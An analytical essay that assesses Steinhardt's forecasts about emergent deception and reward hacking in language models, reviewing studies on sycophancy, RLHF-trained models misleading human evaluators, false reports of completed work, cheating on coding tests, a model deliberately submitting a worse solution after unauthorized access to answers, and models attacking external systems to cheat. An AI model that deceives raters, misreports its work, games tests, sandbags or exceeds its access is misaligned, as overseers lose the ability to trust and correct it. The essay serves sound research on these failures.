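The same formula suggests that 91% may be too high. Steinhardt's calculation averages over successful and failed deceptions. But if the wording of a response decides whether raters catch it, training can favour the deceptions they miss. Deception then increases whenever $p e^{\beta d} + (1-p)e^{\beta c} > e^{\beta h}$, where $p$ is the base model's success rate. With Steinhardt's ratings, the threshold for $p$ is 91% for very small $\beta$, about 60% for $\beta = 1$, and about 37% for $\beta = 2$. Strong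 optimization could therefore teach a model to deceive even if raters would have caught most of its early attempts, as long as it makes some.

### Is doing what humans want the natural generalization?

A year earlier, in 2022, Steinhardt had given a reason for optimism about this problem. He thought that neural networks usually extrapolate sensibly. On a scale from random behaviour (0) to exactly the intended behaviour (10), he rated them at about 8 in unfamiliar situations, provided that their training data are reasonably diverse and their accuracy on familiar cases is high. He concluded that "do what humans actually want" belongs to a fairly simple set of natural generalizations, so picking it out takes little extra information. Training would have little chance of finding it, he wrote, if it and "fool people" were just two points in a limitless space of possible behaviours.

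The two posts are consistent, but the first is less reassuring than it seems. Its argument applies when the training data leave the right behaviour open, whereas the 2023 argument applies when deception earns more reward, so that any tendency to generalize sensibly competes with the training incentive. Steinhardt had also predicted that fairly weak signals would be enough to steer a proficient model, which helps only if those signals favour the right behaviour. Even in 2022 he doubted that supervising a model's outputs could supply the missing information, and he hoped to get it from better interpretability tools.

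In 2023, David Wheaton put the probability of deceptive alignment in transformative AI below 1% by default. This estimate is also compatible with Steinhardt's forecast, because deceptive alignment is narrower than deception in Steinhardt's sense and requires a model to have a long-term goal of its own. Wheaton argued that such goals are hard to train, whereas pretraining would give a model an early understanding of what its trainers want, so training could direct it towards the intended goal before it developed a rival one.

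Wheaton explicitly excluded models that become manipulative because of biases in their oversight, or that optimize directly for reward. Steinhardt's prediction is about these cases, so one can accept both positions. Wheaton even thought researchers should prioritize direct reward optimizers over deceptive alignment if his estimate was right. The arguments still overlap, because Wheaton relies on training examples in which an aligned model and a misaligned one behave differently, and he assumes that the aligned one gets more reward. If raters prefer the misleading answer, training on those examples would reinforce misleading behavior.

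### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what a user believes, is the most studied form of mild deception. Steinhardt cited *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022), which describes tests where a user gives a short biography and an opinion, then asks the model a multiple-choice question on the same topic. Larger Anthropic models took the user's side much more often. The amount of training on human feedback made little difference, and even models with none showed the effect. Reward cannot explain sycophancy in those models, and Steinhardt admitted that he did not see why internet text, which contains so much disagreement, would teach a model to agree.

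nostalgebraist (2023), in *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size*, ran one of these tests on OpenAI's models and got a different result. The base models, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, hardly favoured the user's view. For example, davinci gave it an average probability of about 54%, where 50% is neutral. In an earlier run, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which had further training based on human judgments, gave it about 95% and 93%. Perez asked whether a difference in the statistics explained the disagreement, but nostalgebraist repeated the analysis with Perez's statistic and found much the same. Leo Gao of OpenAI reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4. The discussion did not explain why Anthropic's models behaved differently, but OpenAI's fit Steinhardt's mechanism much better.

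Training without human ratings may also make models more likely to repeat users' opinions. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) compares Google's PaLM with Flan-PaLM, a version that Google trained to follow instructions using existing datasets instead of ratings. At 8 billion parameters, Flan-PaLM repeated the user's opinion 26% more often than PaLM.

Shapira and colleagues measured the incentive most directly. They added pressure from the user, such as a tentative suggestion of a wrong answer, to factual questions. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models, which stand in for human raters during training. The endorsements scored higher on average for about 30–40% of the prompts. The team also sampled several ordinary responses per prompt and kept the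 one with the highest score. As they increased the number of samples, sycophancy rose on the prompts where endorsements scored higher and fell on the others. The incentive therefore predicted the direction of the change, as Steinhardt's method requires, but on most prompts the honest responses scored higher.

The same problem appeared in a commercial product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update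 did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched anyway. User approval had helped both to train the model and to clear it for release, so the release check shared a weakness with the training.

### Misleading evaluators

Agreeing with someone is easier than convincing them that wrong work is right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which Steinhardt co-authored, tested whether ordinary training on human feedback teaches models the harder skill. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 computing students had ten minutes to judge each program.

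| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. The story model invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed its evaluators' own tests even when it was wrong. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

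Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in this experiment. The code cut the stories so short that in about 86–88% of cases the model could not have determined the answer, and the reward model was not given the story. Models trained with the general reward model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then switched to a newer model, gave the full story to both it and the reward model, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, but they found that the original code had also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems.

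They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that Wen and colleagues measured how strongly that incentive affects models in standard training. They seem right, but the flawed experiment is still informative. A model that cannot see the story has no honest way to earn a high rating (a low $h$ in Steinhardt's formula), and a judge that cannot see it rarely catches a false argument (a high $p$). Deception is most rewarded under these conditions, and the model became persuasive instead of accurate. Even if developers avoid cutting off inputs, they will still have to give models some tasks that are too hard for both the model and the judge.

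### False reports of finished work

As models took on longer tasks, they began to report on their own work, and some of the reports were false. In Dataconomy's *OpenAI research finds AI models can scheme and deliberately deceive users* (2025), OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba gives the example of asking ChatGPT to build a website and being told it had done a great job when it hadn't. He called such cases "petty forms of deception" and said OpenAI had seen no consequential scheming in production traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a more serious case from a simulation of internal use, in which GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to present an equation as computed and verified when it was not.

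The safety organization Apollo Research tested how readily models lie to achieve a goal given in their instructions. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 reported a false value in 3% of runs, and in 21% when the instructions pressed the goal more strongly. The corresponding rates were 0% and 1% for the older model o3, and 93% and 99% for a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained only to be helpful. These results show that, depending on their training, models of similar ability can tell the same lie almost never or almost always. They do not show that reward taught GPT-5 to lie, because the goal came from the prompt.

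OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra misrepresented its work about a quarter as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty. When a task needed a search tool that was unavailable, Astra failed to mention this about a tenth as often as Sol. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage deception in its products, so the results can be used to compare the models but not to estimate how often users encounter the problem. OpenAI also warned that models sometimes recognize when they are being tested.

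None of this evidence shows the threshold that Steinhardt predicted. Sycophancy cannot show it, because sycophancy isn't a stark form of deception and raters who notice it have little reason to give the lowest mark. The comparison between Sol and Astra even goes against a simple version of the prediction. OpenAI found Astra better at controlling its written reasoning, less likely to include incriminating information there, and able to evade some monitors when instructed to, yet Astra made fewer false reports than Sol. But OpenAI had also changed the training data and the grading, and evading a monitor on instruction is a different skill from fooling a rater. A test of the prediction would keep the ratings fixed, vary how often the grader catches deception, and see whether models start to deceive near the predicted success rate.

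### Honesty where nobody can check

Steinhardt concluded that researchers should make language models more honest, especially where human annotators cannot verify the answer. These cases matter most because annotators will rarely catch a false answer and may give little credit to a model that admits it doesn't know. If such an admission earns a 3 instead of a 6, the threshold in his formula falls from 91% to 36%.

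Most remedies so far work best when someone knows the answer. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* reports that a short extra round of training on claims whose truth does not depend on the user's opinion reduced sycophancy, but someone has to know which claims are true. Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward whenever a response endorses a user's false belief. They prove that this is the smallest change to the trained model that keeps sycophancy from rising above its starting level, but they have not trained a model this way, and the method also requires knowing that the belief is false. To reduce scheming, OpenAI has tested deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written rules before it acts. OpenAI's system cards now include regular tests for deception. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking* card, for instance, lists two deceptive habits found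 in GPT-5.1 Thinking, one of which was using a calculator tool to avoid citations. Such tests can catch a false claim about an action the system has logged, but not a false answer to a question nobody can settle.

For those questions, researchers would like to read what a model represents internally instead of relying on what it writes. Wen and colleagues tried this with a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. In earlier research, a similar probe separated good programs from bad ones almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. On programs from the model that Wen and colleagues had trained with human-like feedback, their probe did little better than guessing. One possible reason is that this model did not represent its programs as wrong, since a probe for lies cannot find a falsehood that the model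 does not distinguish from the truth. Steinhardt's definition of deception allows for this because it does not require intent.

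## Why would models trained to predict text start to plan and optimize, and have they?

Steinhardt also predicted that AI systems would become strong optimizers. By *optimization power* he meant the number and variety of policies, or rules for choosing actions, that a system weighs up in pursuit of a goal. High optimization power usually takes two things: choosing actions for their long-term consequences, and having many kinds of action to choose from. He compared four systems:

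| System | Time horizon | Breadth of action |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | Medium to long | Narrow: moves on the board |
| A stock trader trained by reinforcement learning | Short to medium | Medium to wide: trades that also affect companies |
| Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model | Medium: to the end of the program | Medium: only text, but programs have effects when they run |
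| A hypothetical personal assistant | Long | Wide: internet access, running code |

The assistant's task is to maximize its user's long-term success and well-being. These sometimes conflict, for example when a rewarding job is stressful, and the assistant could resolve this by persuading the user to want less. Suppose, to simplify, that its reward is how far the user's achievements exceed the user's own standard of success. A weak assistant can increase this reward only by helping the user achieve more, but a stronger one can also lower the standard, perhaps by praising modest ambitions over months, too gradually for the user to notice. Developers could forbid this trick, but a more capable system has more tricks available, so they need to specify the reward much more carefully.

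### Jumps and smooth curves

When Steinhardt wrote the post, his evidence that optimization power increases reward hacking came from two 2022 papers. In one of them, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents to control simulated traffic, an epidemic and a patient's blood glucose, and to play an Atari game. They used nine flawed proxy rewards for training and judged the agents by a separate true reward. As they increased optimization power, mainly by enlarging the networks, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size.

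In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a highway. The true reward favoured short commutes, but the agent was trained on a proxy, average speed. Smaller networks let the car merge, which slowed the others slightly, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp. Suppose the car is one of ten, and all travel at 25 metres per second if it merges. If it stops and the other nine travel at 30, the average rises to 27, but the stopped car never reaches its destination. The smaller networks' behaviour would not have suggested that larger ones would do this.

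Some of the other cases are less convincing. In the epidemic simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. This counts as reward hacking only because the true reward included the political damage from acting before the public saw a reason to. And stopping a car doesn't take much foresight. The experiments connect reward hacking more to general capability than to long-term planning.

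Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied language models. They let a large reward model play the part of the human raters, trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgments, and then optimized against the proxies. One of their methods was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a model writes $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which describes how far the distribution of responses has moved from the starting model's. For best-of-$n$ it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. If $d$ is its square root, the true reward, relative to the start, follows

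$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d).$$

Here $a$ sets the initial gain and $b$ sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. The true reward peaks at $d = a/(2b)$, where the slope, $a - 2bd$, is zero, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, which means picking the best of about 1,400 responses. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a different formula, $d(a - b\log d)$, but an equally smooth curve.

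Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain why the true reward at first rises with the square root of the KL divergence. If the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $n$ is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above average, and the KL divergence is roughly $\log n$. They also prove that a proxy trained on $M$ comparisons cannot support an expected gain above

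$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With $p = 1$, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the limit set by the data by only about 8%. Collecting more ratings is therefore a slow way to make stronger optimization safe.

Pan and colleagues' results suggest that reward hacking increases in jumps, while Gao and colleagues' results suggest that it increases smoothly. The set-ups probably explain much of the difference, because a single new strategy can transform the result of one traffic task but hardly changes an average over thousands of prompts. Gao and colleagues also found that a policy model with 6 billion parameters exploited the proxy no more than one with 1.2 billion, although they tested only those two sizes. They warned that their laws may break down once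 models can deliberately manipulate the reward model, so the smooth curves offer little reassurance about stronger systems.

### From predicting plans to pursuing goals

Training models only to predict the next token is at best a partial precaution against planning, although it gives no reward for anything that happens later. Steinhardt thought that such models would plan less than models trained by reinforcement learning, but would still acquire most of the same machinery. People plan what they write, if only how to end a sentence, and teachers and persuaders aim at effects outside the text. People also write about others with plans, such as characters who pursue a goal through a whole novel. A model that can work out these plans will better predict the next step, so planning lowers the loss. Like chain-of-thought reasoning, planning helps only when several steps go right, so both of Steinhardt's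 principles suggest that it will emerge.

The argument assumes that planning improves prediction enough for training to produce it. A model can often predict the next word without planning, because the text so far already shows how the sentence will continue. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example that after "The capital of Texas", a model can predict "is" without knowing that the capital is Austin.

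There is a bigger gap between simulating a planner and being one. A model that predicts the moves in a chess game between beginners gets the lowest loss by predicting their blunders, even if it could work out the best moves. An optimizer trying to win would play the best moves. Steinhardt accepted that representing plans does not by itself lead a model to hack rewards, and described three ways a model might come to use plans to pursue goals.

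Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards a whole response instead of a single token, so a model can get a higher reward by using what it has learned about planning. But training reinforces whatever behavior raises the reward, and a fixed habit, such as writing longer answers, can do that without planning.

Developers can sample several written solutions to a problem, keep those that reach the correct or most common answer, and train the model to predict them. The model still predicts one token at a time, but each solution it trains on was chosen for the answer it reached. Steinhardt compared this to AlphaZero, a game-playing program whose network learns to predict the results of a search through future moves and so comes to represent long-term plans. A language model might instead learn only what successful solutions look like.

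A prompt can make a model adopt a persona with goals. When Steinhardt asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to play a manipulative woman who wanted a man's bus fare, it listed appeals to his pity and guilt. Adopting a persona this way needs no extra training, but the goal may disappear when the conversation changes.

The difference between simulating a character with a goal and having that goal matters more for some risks than for others. If a model can send emails, a simulated manipulator's emails reach people just as a real one's would. A goal that lasts for one task is enough for reward hacking. Deceptive alignment, however, requires a goal that persists across tasks and parameter updates, and a model's ability to play many characters with different goals is poor evidence that it has such a goal of its own.

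### Planning a rhyme

In 2025, Anthropic found evidence of planning in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Internal features representing "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the middle of the line to lead up to "habit". In 25 other poems, they activated the features for a word of their choice, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated.

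Other models plan ahead less. Hanna and Ameisen say a model is planning only if an internal representation causes it to produce both a later word and the words that prepare for it. They gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows. The smallest models always chose "a", and the 14-billion-parameter model usually chose correctly. On couplets, even the larger models seldom planned far ahead.

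Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that in three model families, the coming rhyme becomes easier to read from the internal state at the line break as models grow. They then replaced that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, in up to 63% of samples. In two other large models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the information was present at the line break but had little effect on the rhyme. *What's the Plan?* describes simpler methods for steering rhymes in many models, but Ma and Rui note that in most open models of up to 30 billion parameters, the place to intervene is the last word of the first line. Those models may simply look back at the word they have to rhyme with.

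These results support Steinhardt's claim that language models acquire some mechanisms for planning and that these grow with scale, though unevenly. But the rhyme Claude 3.5 Haiku plans is only about eight tokens ahead, and the model had further training after pretraining, so prediction alone may not have taught it to plan. Models write much longer plans in their chains of thought, including some for getting a high score without doing the task.

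### Reward hacking on coding and agent tasks

In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's reasoning model o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of software tasks. Cheating was over 43 times more common on AI research tasks, perhaps because the model could see the whole scoring function, and on one of these tasks it cheated in every run. When METR asked after one cheating attempt whether the plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" all ten times. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference, so misunderstanding the task cannot explain the behaviour. METR attributes the cheating to reinforcement learning, which rewards strategies that score well, even when they involve cheating.

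In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested this by comparing four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model exploited flaws in its tasks more often, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on others. Greater capability explains some of the increase, since the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough in a task to cheat. Letting a model reason for longer also raised the rate, but only slightly and not on every task.

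Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, came closer to the cause. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, one set implying that the grader rewards finishing the task and the other that it rewards honesty. Each copy then faced a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. They used checkpoints of o3 from a training run without safety training:

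| Checkpoint | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke it if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during reinforcement learning, so the model's behaviour came to depend much more on what it believed the grader wanted. These rates do not apply to the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training.

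Learning to cheat can also make models misbehave in other ways. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a November 2025 Anthropic study of reward hacking in production-style training. Models that learned to hack also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable, worked better. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports an independent replication of both the spread of misbehaviour and the benefit of inoculation prompting, in a simple open-source environment.

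Rogero also collects rates from 2026. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one benchmark. On another, the software company Cursor judged that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions came from retrieving a known answer. Transluce, Steinhardt's own organization, found agents overstating their success and weakening oversight in real coding sessions, and rated nearly 2% as severe. These numbers measure different things, so they cannot show a trend. Evidence on whether more capable models hack more is mixed. Two of the benchmarks Rogero discusses suggest that they generally do, with exceptions for GPT models in one and Claude models in the other. A third suggests the opposite.

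The most serious cases involve both foresight and a wide range of actions. According to an Anthropic system card that Højmark and colleagues cite, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, has warned that training rewards high scores instead of real help, that models are learning to game the grading, and that this could end in an AI takeover. The evidence supports his claim about grading, but a takeover would require much more than that.

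### Was the forecast right?

Steinhardt gave a probability of more than 50% that both emergent deception and emergent optimization would lead to reward hacking in future models. He set no date and no test, so any verdict on the forecast depends on criteria chosen afterwards. A fair minimum is that some later model gets a high score by misleading whoever judges its work, and that some later model does so by carrying out a plan aimed at the score instead of the task. By that standard, both had happened by mid-2025, after the flattering GPT-4o update and METR's report on o3.

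Steinhardt deserves only modest credit for this. Deception in his sense earns equal or better reward by definition, so it is close to a form of reward hacking, and he thought mild cases already existed in 2023. His stated probability was also cautious. Under a common scoring rule, which squares the distance between the forecast and the outcome, a 51% forecast gets a penalty of 0.24 if the event happens, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

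It is harder to test whether optimization caused the hacking. The comparisons before and after training and the o3 checkpoints are good evidence for reinforcement learning, the first of Steinhardt's three routes. The role of planning is less certain, because reward can produce strange behaviour without it. Rogero describes how an OpenAI reward model for a "nerdy" persona happened to favour mentions of goblins, and several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning them excessively. A direct test would vary a model's ability to plan while keeping its reward and training the same. The comparison of reasoning effort comes closest, and it showed a weak effect.

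### The search for learned optimizers

Steinhardt concluded that researchers should try to understand learned optimizers better. He referred readers to Hubinger and colleagues, who had coined the term *mesa-optimization* for when a trained model is itself an optimizer. Interpretability researchers have since found some components of learned optimization. Besides the work on rhymes, Ma and Rui cite 2024 evidence that a chess-playing network learned to look ahead. But the goals in these studies are a word or a good move, and none identifies an objective that a language model pursues across tasks.

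Højmark and colleagues avoid this difficulty by testing what a model's behaviour depends on, which does not require finding an optimizer inside the network. They changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning partly because capable models can recognize a simpler test. When a prompt openly described a conflict between the grader and the user, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and wrote the code the user preferred. The method still cannot distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another goal, and only the second would be deceptively aligned.
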